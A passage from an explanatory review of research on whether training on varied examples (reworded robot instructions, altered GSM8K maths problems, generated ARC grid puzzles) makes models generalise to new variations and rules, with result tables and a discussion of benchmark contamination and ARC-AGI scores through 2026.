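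The researchers trained OpenVLA further on its own demonstrations, replacing the original instructions with 210 rewordings written by a language model. They also trained a control for the same number of steps on the same demonstrations, but with the original instructions. Any improvement from extra training alone would appear in the control too.

| Further training | Original wording | Rewordings from the repair | Rewordings left out of the repair |
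|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Original instructions (control) | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Reworded instructions | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

Rewording lowered the untouched model's score by 38 percentage points and still lowered the control's by 32. After the repair, the model scored 2 points higher on rewordings than on the original wording, a difference well within the margin of error. It outscored the control by 32.8 points on the rewordings it had trained on and by 27.2 points on new ones.

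The gain was smaller for OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version that was already fairly robust. On a set of tasks where the robot can work out what to do only from the instruction, the repaired model beat the control by 9.6 points on trained phrasings and 4.8 on held-out ones. The held-out phrasings were milder and lowered the control's score by 7.2 points, compared with 10 for the trained phrasings, so there was less loss to repair. Both gains are uncertain by about 4 points either way. The held-out gain is real but modest, and the data do not show precisely how much smaller it is than the gain on trained phrasings.

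A robot that ignored its instructions would also be unaffected by rewording. Li, Tan and colleagues checked for this by giving OpenVLA the instruction for a different task in the same scene. It completed the original task only 2.8 per cent of the time after the repair, compared with 2.4 per cent before, so the repair had not made it ignore its instructions.

The held-out rewordings added polite openings and filler words, but a language model had written these too, so they are new instances with some change of style. Typing errors and odd capital letters are a clearer case of a new kind of variation, because the repair included none. They lowered the original model's score by 28.8 points and the repaired model's by 6.8. Some of these instructions were also reworded, which makes the test a little easier than it sounds. Still, this is good evidence of transfer to the third of the four levels,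 though the transfer is incomplete.

The tasks stayed the same, so the experiment did not test a new rule. All the rewordings also kept the original references to objects. On the same tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by 10.4 points with Li, Tan and colleagues' rewordings and by about 33 points on LIBERO-Para, a separate test that also varies the names of objects. A robot that follows "would you kindly pick up the bowl" may still fail on "pick up the dish". Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026) do report gains on unseen tasks in *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*. They varied the wording, including descriptions of objects, but also cut long demonstrations into separately labelled steps, which gives a robot new skills to combine as well as new words.

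### Why some repairs spread

One likely reason is that some models already have the ability they need. OpenVLA is built on Llama 2, a language model trained on a vast amount of text before it was adapted to control a robot arm. Llama 2 had presumably learned that many sentences can make the same request, but training on ten fixed sentences did not require that knowledge. A few hundred rewordings may have been enough to get the model to use it again. Min and colleagues gave much the same explanation for BERT. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch had no such ability to begin with. Earlier training isn't enough by itself, though, since ViT-B/16 had plenty of it and its repairs still did not carry over between blur and noise.

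The other likely reason is similarity between the patch and the next failure. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, compared two ways of altering the camera images that robot models see in training. One blends each image with a random photograph, and the other shifts the image by a few pixels. They applied the changes only to the critic, the part of the system that estimates during training how well the robot is doing, because training collapsed when the part that chooses the robot's actions saw altered images. They then tested the robots in scenes with other kinds of visual change. These are the success rates for GR00T N1.5, one of the two models they trained:

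| Images in training | Sensor noise | New camera position | New object layout | Average of five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 50.4% | 39.4% | 62.3% | 66.0% |
| Blended | 59.3% | 34.0% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| Shifted | 58.4% | 58.8% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| Blended and shifted | 55.8% | 42.3% | 67.5% | 69.0% |

Shifting the image helped most with new camera positions and layouts, which also move things around in the picture. Blending helped with noise but not with new layouts or camera positions, and it may have made new camera positions harder. Grooten and Vanschoren conclude that each augmentation transfers best to the change it most resembles. But resemblance can't fully explain the results, because shifting helped with noise almost as much as blending did. They trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Using both augmentations together worked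 less well than shifting alone, so their benefits do not simply add up.

People also can't reliably judge by eye which variations a model will treat as similar. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise look alike, but removing them takes different operations. A polite request and a misspelt one look different, but a model that can recover the same meaning from both needs only one procedure to act on them. Developers usually can't see which case they are dealing with, but they can find out by leaving at least one whole kind of variation out of the repair and testing on it afterwards, as Geirhos and colleagues did with noise and Li, Tan and colleagues did with typing errors.

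## Does training on rewritten maths problems make reasoning robust?

School maths problems make it easy to train a model on some kinds of variation and test it on another. A researcher can change a problem's names, numbers or wording, or add an irrelevant detail, and still calculate the right answer automatically. GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, two sets of altered problems from 2024, are commonly used to test whether a language model still reasons correctly after such changes. Both are based on GSM8K, a collection of several thousand primary-school word problems.

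### Templates and other changes

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues made GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. One template is about a cook who peels some food and then fries it in batches. It has blanks for her name, the food, the number of pieces she peels per minute (p), the number in each batch (b), the minutes a batch takes (t) and the total number of pieces (n). Whatever the values, the answer in minutes is

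n/p + (n/b) × t

With p = 10, b = 25, t = 8 and n = 100, that comes to 10 + 32 = 42. Each blank has a list of allowed values, and p and b must both divide n exactly, so each template defines a task family.

Qintong Li and colleagues made GSM-Plus by altering all 1,319 GSM8K test problems in several ways. Some alterations change a number, for example from 16 to 20, from 16 to 1600 or from 2 to 2.5. Others reword the question or add a detail that is on topic but not needed to solve the problem. If a model has trained only on ordinary problems, the longer numbers test it on a wider range than it has seen, and the unneeded details test it on a new kind of variation.

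### Which drops remain

In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that every model they tested did worse when only the numbers changed, and that adding one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent. In *AbstRaL* (2025), Gao, Bosselut and colleagues measured similar drops on GSM-Plus. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 2024 maths model from Alibaba, solved 91.8 per cent of the original problems, 90.5 per cent of the reworded ones, 84.1 per cent of those with changed numbers and 76.3 per cent of those with a useless detail added. Rewording barely affected this model, but adding a useless detail reduced the number of problems it solved by about a sixth.

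Most tests of this kind draw variants at random, which can miss the hardest ones. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for hard variants instead. They scored each variant by how unusual the model's internal state was while it wrote its answer. Let h be the average of that state over the answer, and let μ and Σ be its mean and covariance over up to 200 right answers to other variants of the same template. The score is

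(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

which is large when h lies far from the cluster of right answers. The search changes one blank at a time, keeps the 16 variants with the highest scores and repeats this 15 times. The score is a fairly good sign of failure. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one to the same template about 80 per cent of the time.

On random GSM-Symbolic variants, accuracy was 9.7 per cent lower than on the original problems for the smallest model, which has 3 billion weights, but only 2.2 per cent lower for Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. On the hard variants that the search found, accuracy was 17.6 per cent lower for the smallest model and 9.0 per cent lower for Qwen, but only 2.3 per cent lower for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The hard variants used the same number ranges as the random ones, so bigger numbers don't explain the larger drops.

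A search for failures will find some in almost any imperfect model, so these larger drops describe unlucky cases, not typical use. Mondorf and colleagues show that small drops on random variants can hide larger ones, but they tested only models from 2024, so their results don't settle how the leading models of 2026 would do.

### Fine-tuning on easy and hard variants

Mondorf and colleagues then used the variants for training. They collected 8,694 variants that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had got wrong and sorted them by score into three equal groups. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group, using correct worked solutions, and tested the copies on 990 other variants. They also split the test variants that the original model had got wrong into three groups of 133, on which it scores zero by definition.

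| Training variants | All test variants | Easy, initially wrong | Medium, initially wrong | Hard, initially wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.29% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Easy | 72.93% | 78.20% | 60.15% | 36.84% |
| Medium | 81.11% | 75.94% | 85.71% | 53.38% |
| Hard | 83.03% | 73.68% | 85.71% | 85.71% |

Training on hard variants helped with easy ones almost as much as training on easy ones did, but training on easy variants helped much less with hard ones. If the model had learned each template's rule from the easy variants, it should have done about equally well on both. Arithmetic slips probably explain only part of the gap. Among the answers Mondorf and colleagues examined, those with medium scores typically contained small calculation errors, but those with the highest scores often went badly wrong.

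Fine-tuning also seems to have introduced errors that the table doesn't show. The original model presumably answered the 591 test variants outside the three groups correctly. The counts behind the percentages imply that each fine-tuned copy got between 74 and 102 of these wrong. This estimate is rough because the reported figures don't quite agree. A starting score of 69.29 per cent means 304 wrong answers, but the three groups contain 399.

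The bigger limitation is that the test closely resembled the training data. Mondorf and colleagues describe the split as "by template", but the test variants came from all 99 templates in the experiment, ten from each. At least 87 of those templates must also have supplied training variants, since none supplied more than 100. The test therefore mostly used new variants of templates that were also used in training. It doesn't show whether the best copy would do better on a problem from a new template, on numbers outside the usual ranges or on a problem with an irrelevant detail.

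### When the variants become public

The same experiment shows how a published benchmark could lose its value. The GSM-Symbolic templates are public, so anyone can generate thousands of variants from them. Training on fewer than 3,000 variants raised Llama's score by nearly 14 points. If such variants get into a model's training data, deliberately or along with other text from the web, the model may show almost no drop on GSM-Symbolic yet be no better at other rewritten problems.

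Models may already have memorised the original problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 95 of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, but only 87.7 per cent of versions with new names and numbers. Gao and colleagues suggest contamination as a possible cause. The original problems have been public for longer than the templates, and a model that had memorised the original answers would show this pattern. If it later memorised enough variants too, the gap would close. A smaller drop in a newer model is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also write new templates.

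### Practising the arithmetic alone

Some failures on changed numbers are errors in arithmetic rather than in understanding the problem. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (Gangwar, Bhat and Kani, 2025) gives the example of a man who buys 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than chicken sausages. FlanT5-Large, a small Google model, correctly set up the sum 6 + 38 but got 42 instead of 44. Gangwar and colleagues generated nearly 1.3 million bare calculations, with numbers of up to seven digits, instead of adding more word problems. They trained small models on these calculations first and then on GSM8K.

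Training on the calculations raised FlanT5-Large's score on the GSM8K test from 22.4 to 27.7 per cent when the model also trained on a version of GSM8K with many solutions to each question. Its score on SVAMP, whose problems vary in structure so that simple heuristics fail, rose from 23.2 to 33.3 per cent. With the original GSM8K training set, which is much smaller, FlanT5-Large still improved, but GPT-2 Large's score on the GSM8K test fell from 8.5 to 7.1 per cent. Gangwar and colleagues think the arithmetic training had made GPT-2 harder to adapt to other tasks.

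In another experiment, models trained on a general set of about a million instructions did better on problems with substituted or longer numbers when the set also included the calculations.

Practice at bare sums did carry over to word problems, which look quite different, but it should mainly help with the arithmetic they share. A model that mistakenly subtracts the number of green apples may now do the subtraction correctly and still get the wrong answer.

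### Training on the abstract problem

Gao and colleagues wanted a way to make models robust without adding more instances. In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a problem where Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older. Data augmentation would add versions about Zhou, who is 15, and Amy, who is 37. Their method, AbstRaL, instead trains the model to write a + b = c and leaves the values until later. It has four steps:

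1. A large language model replaces the numbers in the problem with symbols, so that 12 becomes in0 and 2 becomes in1, and records the values.
2. The trained model reads the problem with symbols in it, splits the question into smaller questions and answers them in symbols. Here it should write in0 + in1 = out0.
3. A script extracts the equations from this answer.
4. An equation solver puts the values back in and calculates 14.

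The training is for the second step. The model first imitates 6,386 rewritten solutions from the GSM8K training set. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and receives a numerical reward for good ones. A right final answer earns 2.5 points. The equations earn up to 1.5 more, depending on how closely they match the reference:

r = 1.5 × (1 − d/m)

where d is the number of symbols that need inserting, deleting or replacing to turn one version into the other, and m is the length of the longer version. If the model writes in0 − in1 = out0, one symbol in five is wrong. It earns 1.2 points for the equation and nothing for the answer, so it still gets some credit for being close.

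The table compares AbstRaL's results on GSM-Plus with those of the original model with eight worked examples in its prompt, and with those of the same kind of training on ordinary GSM8K solutions.

| Model | Method | Original problems | Changed numbers | Useless detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Worked examples only | 42.4% | 34.8% | 22.7% |
| | Ordinary solutions | 38.0% | 30.9% | 15.2% |
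| | AbstRaL | 46.7% | 46.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Worked examples only | 85.7% | 77.5% | 74.0% |
| | Ordinary solutions | 82.3% | 67.8% | 54.7% |
| | AbstRaL | 85.1% | 85.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Worked examples only | 91.8% | 84.1% | 76.3% |
| | Ordinary solutions | 93.4% | 86.0% | 81.5% |
| | AbstRaL | 89.2% | 89.1% | 82.3% |

With AbstRaL, changing the numbers makes almost no difference to accuracy, largely because the model that does the reasoning is given symbols instead of numbers. Llama scored the same 85.06 per cent on the original problems, on longer numbers and on substituted numbers, presumably because all three versions look the same once the numbers are replaced. The first step supplies the variables that Marcus's definition of a rule requires. Outside tools are not essential, since the smallest model still scored 46.0 per cent on changed numbers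 when it had to do all four steps itself.

Useless details make a problem a harder test for the trained model, because their numbers also become symbols and the model has to work out which ones to ignore. AbstRaL scored higher than worked examples by 13.8 points for the smallest model in the table, 4.5 for Llama and 6.0 for the maths model. But ordinary training helped the maths model nearly as much. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not in the table, AbstRaL's gain over worked examples was only 0.15 points.

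The gains on problems with a useless detail also seem to depend more on how the solutions are laid out than on the symbols. AbstRaL's solutions list the smaller questions first and quote the relevant facts before each step. When Gao and colleagues removed these features but kept the symbols, the maths model's score fell from 82.3 to 66.8 per cent on problems with a useless detail, but only from 89.1 to 88.4 per cent on problems with changed numbers.

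These results don't show that abstraction works better than augmentation, because the ordinary training used unaltered GSM8K problems without added variants. The closest comparison for changed numbers is the LPDS experiment with the same Llama model, where training on variants raised accuracy by up to 13.7 points on a test full of hard cases. AbstRaL raised accuracy from 82.4 to 86.2 per cent on random GSM-Symbolic variants, an easier test with less room to improve. But AbstRaL's test problems were not in its training set, while most of the LPDS templates had supplied training examples. Mondorf and colleagues did not test problems with useless details, so there is no comparable figure for augmentation.

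Gao and colleagues also tested their models on other subjects and harder maths, which comes closer to testing new rules. The maths model's score rose from 43.7 to 54.8 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only from 83.5 to 83.9 per cent on the competition problems in MATH. On AIME, a 2024 competition paper, it rose from 13.3 to 16.7 per cent, which is one more problem out of 30.

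### Rules for rearranging letters

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studies chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers trained models from scratch on strings of letters to rule out any help from earlier training.

The main experiments use two operations. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate result as well as the answer.

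The models made no mistakes on combinations they had trained on. But when the training data included every combination except moving the first letter to the end twice, they solved only 0.01 per cent of the problems that required this, even though their intermediate steps were always correct. Starting from APPLE, a model would correctly write PPLEA. It would then probably replace each letter with another, as it had done after this step in training, and answer CCYRN instead of PLEAP.

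In another test, models that had only ever changed the letters and then moved one of them had to do the two operations in reverse order. They got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model could follow the familiar order and still reach the right answer. A researcher who marked only the answers would have concluded that the models had learned the new order.

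A little fine-tuning fixed failures like these. The model generally learned new combinations quickly when they made up about 0.015 per cent of the data, or 15 examples in every 100,000. Because so few examples can't have covered all the possible strings, the model must have learned something more general than a list of answers. But it still needed examples of the new combination, as the networks in the SCAN experiments did for "jump".

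Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning works only on problems close to the training data. They support this with an upper bound on a model's average loss on test problems, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n)

R_train is the average training loss, B is the largest possible loss on one problem and n is the number of training examples. Δ measures how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution, from 0 to 1. The bound is weaker support than it looks, because once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least B, which no model's loss can exceed. A model may fail when Δ is large, but it won't necessarily. For example, if the training copies of the apple problem only use numbers up to 20 and every test problem uses larger ones, Δ is 1, but a model that has learned to subtract will still get every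 test problem right.

Critics can also object that small models trained from scratch on letter puzzles are a poor guide to large language models. These models had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and in the tests described here they were trained on at most three combinations of operations. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained needed thousands of tasks before they switched to the rule, so failure after three combinations is not surprising. A large language model has been trained on many more operations and may already be able to repeat one.

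Zhao and colleagues also ran experiments on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, two models with extensive earlier training, and report the same overall pattern. That weakens the objection about size. To address the objection about variety, they would need to train on many more operations and test whether the models could combine a held-out operation with the rest, as Moisio and colleagues did with verbs and modifiers.

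## What do generated grid puzzles show about learning rules?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of grid puzzles with hundreds of different rules, so it has far more variety than the letter problems. Researchers have written programs that generate new puzzles from many of those rules, so an experimenter can vary the number of examples and the number of rules separately.

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same hidden rule turns the input grid of each pair into its output grid, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new input. In one puzzle, the rule joins scattered horizontal bars into a single stack. Grids can have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

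Chollet and colleagues say that every ARC puzzle follows its own logic, so nobody can prepare for it in advance. A hidden puzzle is therefore meant to follow a new rule, which is the furthest of the four levels of test. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic concepts such as objects and simple arithmetic. At least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle used to test solvers in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in 2025.

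The simplest way to get more puzzles is to rotate, flip or recolour all the grids of an existing one. This can change the rule, because a mirror image of "shift everything right" is "shift everything left". RE-ARC, which Michael Hodel released in 2024, uses hand-written programs to generate new examples of the same rule for each of the 400 training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original set. BARC and NVARC use a language model to write puzzles with new rules. The NVARC team won the 2025 ARC contest. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, report that the team trained its model on 3.26 million examples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90 per cent of them synthetic.

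### More examples and more families

Nishat and colleagues used ARC-TGI, a collection of 461 programs that each generate the puzzles of one task family. They fine-tuned three small language models on selected families based on ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. Two of them, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen1.5-MoE, are from Alibaba, and the second uses only 2.7 billion of its 14.3 billion weights at a time. The third, Google's T5Gemma, has about 2 billion weights and encodes the whole prompt before it starts to answer. The three had different earlier training, so the results do not show which design is best.

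In the depth experiment, Nishat and colleagues trained the models on 10 to 100 examples from each of 200 puzzle families, then tested them on 30 new puzzles from each of 191 of those families. They report results by family and give no overall score. Families that were hard after 10 examples were often still hard after 100, and accuracy on some families fell as the number of examples increased. Qwen3 solved more than 80 per cent of new puzzles in about 50 of the 191 families but stayed near zero in many others.

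In the breadth experiment, the models trained on 50 examples from each of 60 to 193 families. The test always used the same 50 families, and every training set included them.

| Families in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen1.5-MoE | T5Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 39.3% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 43.8% | 41.5% | 9.7% |
| 140 | 49.3% | 43.2% | 12.7% |
| 193 | 51.6% | 45.0% | 13.0% |

Practice on other families therefore seems to have helped the models with the 50 they were already practising, perhaps because the rules share steps. But the total number of training puzzles also rose from 3,000 to 9,650, which may explain some of the gain. Qwen3 improved on only 19 of the 50 families, and it got worse on one where it had done well.

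Both experiments are new-instance tests. The obvious way to find out whether breadth helps with new rules is to test models on generated families that were absent from training. ARC-TGI would allow such a test, but Nishat and colleagues do not report one.

### The same rules on other grid sizes

The grid-size experiment kept 123 families and varied only grid size. One copy of each model trained on grids of up to 15 × 15 cells and another on larger grids, each with 50 examples per family.

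| Model | Small test grids, trained on small | Small test grids, trained on large | Large test grids, trained on large | Large test grids, trained on small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 51.4% | 65.0% | 24.3% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1% | 36.4% | 42.4% | 12.7% |
| T5Gemma | 64.4% | 45.0% | 33.9% | 5.9% |

What the models learned carried over better from large grids to small ones than the other way round. On small test grids, a model trained on large grids scored 17 to 19 points lower than one trained on small grids. On large test grids, a model trained on small grids scored 28 to 41 points lower than one trained on large grids. Nishat and colleagues compare each model's scores on the two test sets and single out T5Gemma, which trained on large grids but scored 11 points higher on small ones, probably because small grids are easier for it. Compared on the same test puzzles, T5Gemma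 follows the same pattern as the other models.

Some of the loss on large grids could come from occasional errors in single cells. If a model got each cell right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 80 per cent of 15 × 15 grids but only 41 per cent of 30 × 30 grids. Size alone can't explain the result, because Qwen3 solved 65 per cent of the large puzzles when it had trained on that size. The scores don't show whether training on small grids taught it rules that only worked on those grids, or taught it the general rules without enough practice at reading and writing long grids.

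In another experiment, Nishat and colleagues trained models to write a short Python program that performs the transformation, then ran the program on the test input. Qwen1.5-MoE solved 59.0 per cent of puzzles this way, compared with 33.7 per cent when it wrote the output grid directly. Qwen3 rose from 44.3 to 52.3 per cent and T5Gemma from 0 to 16.1 per cent. A program is close to what Marcus meant by a rule, since it applies the same operations to any input. But the training examples for this experiment contained the rule written as code, which is more help than variants usually give. The study also did not test whether the programs worked on larger grids.

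### Back to the original puzzles

Nishat and colleagues also tested the models on the original ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Qwen3 had solved 54.4 per cent of new puzzles from its training families, but it solved at best 3.5 per cent of the originals (14 of 400). Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 32.8 to 2.75 per cent and T5Gemma from 21.1 to 2.0 per cent.

Even these figures are on the high side, because each is a model's best result from tests at several points in training. Qwen3 scored 3.0 per cent after three passes through the training data, 0.25 per cent after ten and 3.5 per cent after 25, so longer training on the generated families did not steadily improve its results on the original puzzles. The originals are both new to the models and harder than the generated puzzles, and the experiment can't separate the effects of novelty and difficulty.

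### When augmentation supplies the test

The NVARC model and several other strong contest entries use test-time fine-tuning. Just before answering a puzzle, the model trains on that puzzle's demonstrations, usually in many rotated and recoloured copies. This might let the model learn a new rule at that point.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, Ouellette (2025) tested this on simple puzzles where he controlled all the training data. The 14 training rules used flips, shifts by one cell and recolouring. The seven test rules were new combinations of similar operations, except for "shift left", which only changed the direction. He trained a language model with half a billion weights from scratch on the 14 rules, then fine-tuned it on each test puzzle. He did this once without and once with flipped and rotated copies.

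| Test rule | Without flips and rotations | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Shift right, then turn everything green | 10% | 40% |
| Flip left to right, then shift right | 10% | 70% |
| Shift diagonally up and right | 40% | 40% |
| Rotate by 180 degrees | 0% | 0% |
| Flip left to right, shift right, flip top to bottom | 0% | 0% |
| Turn everything green, then shift diagonally | 10% | 10% |
| Shift left | 0% | 90% |

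Training included "shift right" but not "shift left". But when a program flips both grids of a "shift right" puzzle, it creates a "shift left" puzzle, so the model had already practised the supposedly new rule. Ouellette traced the jump from 10 to 70 per cent to a less obvious case. One training rule shifts everything up a row and then flips the grid top to bottom, which is the same as flipping it first and then shifting everything down. Rotating the grids a quarter turn anticlockwise turns this into "flip left to right, then shift right", which is the rule in the test.

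With ten puzzles per rule, correct answers rose from 7 to 25 out of 70, and 15 of the 18 extra answers came from these two rules. The other five rules cannot be made by flipping or rotating a training rule, and on those, correct answers rose only from 6 to 9 out of 50.

The same model did much better when it started from its ordinary pre-trained weights. With flips and rotations, it solved 50 per cent of the test puzzles without test-time fine-tuning and 90 per cent with it. Ouellette suggests that the model had already learned to shift and flip tables of numbers in its earlier training, and that test-time fine-tuning drew this knowledge out. That is plausible, but he could not check what the earlier training contained. On the last three combinations before "shift left" in the table, test-time fine-tuning raised the pre-trained model's score from 3 right answers out of 30 to 24. If he is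 right, all of that gain came from knowledge the model already had.

GridCoder 2, which Ouellette designed himself, did best among the systems trained only on the 14 rules. It writes a program one instruction at a time, runs each instruction and uses the result to choose the next. It solved 80 per cent of the test puzzles when it could search for up to three minutes for a program that reproduced the demonstrated outputs, but the same network solved only 10 per cent when it had to take its first choice at each step. So the training examples alone had not taught the network to produce the new combinations reliably. GridCoder 2 needed the search to find them, and it built its programs from blocks that a person had chosen. Those blocks could express solutions to only 18 of the real ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles, and GridCoder 2 solved 15 of these, or 1.5 per cent of the whole training set.

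### Which generated puzzles help

Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, trained small networks from scratch and compared sets of generated puzzles. Besides the ordinary puzzles, the networks trained on nothing extra, on RE-ARC examples made for ARC-AGI-1, or on a new set called Re-ARC2, which covers all 1,000 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. All the networks also saw many rotated and recoloured copies. These are the results on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, with two attempts each:

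| Generated examples in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| Made for ARC-AGI-1 | 28.5% |
| Matched to ARC-AGI-2 | 37.2% |

New examples of known rules therefore doubled the score, even though the networks already had plenty of transformed copies. Increasing the transformed copies of each Re-ARC2 puzzle from 10 to 100 raised accuracy by about one point, less than the usual variation between runs.

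Networks trained on the matched set did better than those trained on the ARC-AGI-1 set, but matching may not be the reason. RE-ARC already covered 391 of the 1,000 training puzzles, and Re-ARC2 added programs for the other 609, so the networks trained on the matched set saw extra examples of many more rules. Separating the two effects would require comparing sets with equal numbers of rules.

These networks had also seen examples of the evaluation rules during training. They identify each puzzle by a stored vector, so they had to train on the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations, though never on the test answers. In a stricter experiment, Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues took a network trained on ARC-AGI-1, froze its shared weights and let it learn only a small memory for each new puzzle from that puzzle's demonstrations. It solved 12.2 per cent of 114 unseen ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles. The shared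 weights had evidently learned something useful for new rules, but not enough to solve most of the puzzles.

Training on a very large number of new rules was less successful. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules and checked that each rule behaved differently from the others on a fixed set of test grids. They rejected any puzzle that could be solved by one of 12 simple shortcuts, such as cropping the grid or swapping two colours. They then trained the NVARC model further on mixtures of real and generated puzzles and tested it on 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

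The original NVARC model averaged 29.0 per cent. Further training on 1,920 records of real puzzles raised the average to 31.7 per cent over 22 runs. When the training also included all 95,993 generated puzzles, the score was 28.6 per cent. That was a single run, and identical set-ups typically varied by about 2 points, but models trained with other generated sets also scored below the real-puzzle average, at between 26.5 and 29.3 per cent.

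Another of these sets contained 36,000 puzzles generated by just 72 programs. Training on it, with 1,090 real puzzles mixed in, raised accuracy from 5.8 to 61.7 per cent on new puzzles from the same programs. On a sample of 47 real evaluation puzzles, correct answers fell from 9 to 8. Testing only on the generator's puzzles would not have shown that the improvement did not carry over to the real sample.

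A likely reason is that the 12,000 rules, though all different, did not vary in the way real puzzles do. They all came from a few fixed sequences of steps, such as selecting an object, changing its shape and drawing the result. The output had the same shape as the input in 10 per cent of the generated pairs, compared with 70 per cent in the public evaluation set. Every generated input also had a colour key in its border in the same format, so a model could learn one way of reading it that worked for every generated puzzle. The rules in Re-ARC2, by contrast, came from puzzles that people had designed for ARC.

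The studies also started with different models. Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues used untrained networks, while the NVARC model had already trained on a huge set of synthetic puzzles and may have had little to gain from more. But that training alone had not made it a good solver. When Nguyen and Trinh ran the original model without test-time fine-tuning or its usual search for answers, it scored 10.4 per cent.

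### Does success depend on knowledge coverage?

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that the leading models' reasoning was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". In their view, current systems can reliably automate a type of task if the training data cover enough of the relevant knowledge and there is a way to check the answers. They think people's reasoning depends less on what they already know.

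As evidence, they point out that reasoning systems did well in 2025 on ARC-AGI-2, the International Mathematical Olympiad and competitive programming. They also describe a program that repeatedly checks and revises a model's answers. The program raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent. They say this approach works only if the model already knows the domain well enough.

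These successes fit the claim but don't really test it, because all three areas have checkable answers and presumably plenty of related training data, so a general reasoner would also be expected to do well. A better test would compare areas that are equally difficult but have very different coverage in the training data. Chollet and colleagues also describe CompressARC, a tiny network that trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, so a system can solve some of the puzzles without practising on others.

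Results for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, suggest that coverage isn't enough on its own. Nguyen and Trinh cite tests on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contest. The model scored 42.4 per cent when it reasoned at length, 22.8 per cent with less reasoning and 1.5 per cent with none, although its weights, and so its stored knowledge, were the same each time. Nguyen and Trinh then trained it to answer without reasoning, using about 36,000 generated puzzles and 1,200 real examples, but it scored only 2.1 per cent. Practice on variants did not replace finding the rule from the demonstrations. These results don't refute the claim that coverage matters, since the model might need both broad knowledge and long reasoning.

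### Scores since January 2026

The winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24.0 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh have since scored 56.7 per cent on the other hidden set, the semi-private puzzles, with an open model that ran within the contest's limit of twelve hours on four graphics cards. The model could also write programs and check them against the demonstrations, so part of its score, like GridCoder 2's, comes from search.

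Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen much faster. This version, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with interactive environments, where the player has to explore and work out the goal. People can solve all of the environments. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in the foundation's July report, *Claude Opus 5*.

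In September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, each from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the environment. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which the foundation uses for every company's models so that their scores can be compared. It scored 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. The 37-point difference shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

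Because the test environments are hidden, a rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months is hard to explain if models can only repeat what they have stored. It fits the broader claim about coverage better, since developers could have generated practice environments like those in the test once the format was public. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to see whether they did. As Chollet argued in 2019, enough practice of that kind can produce a high score without much ability to generalise. But the rise could equally have come from models getting better at exploring and reasoning in general.

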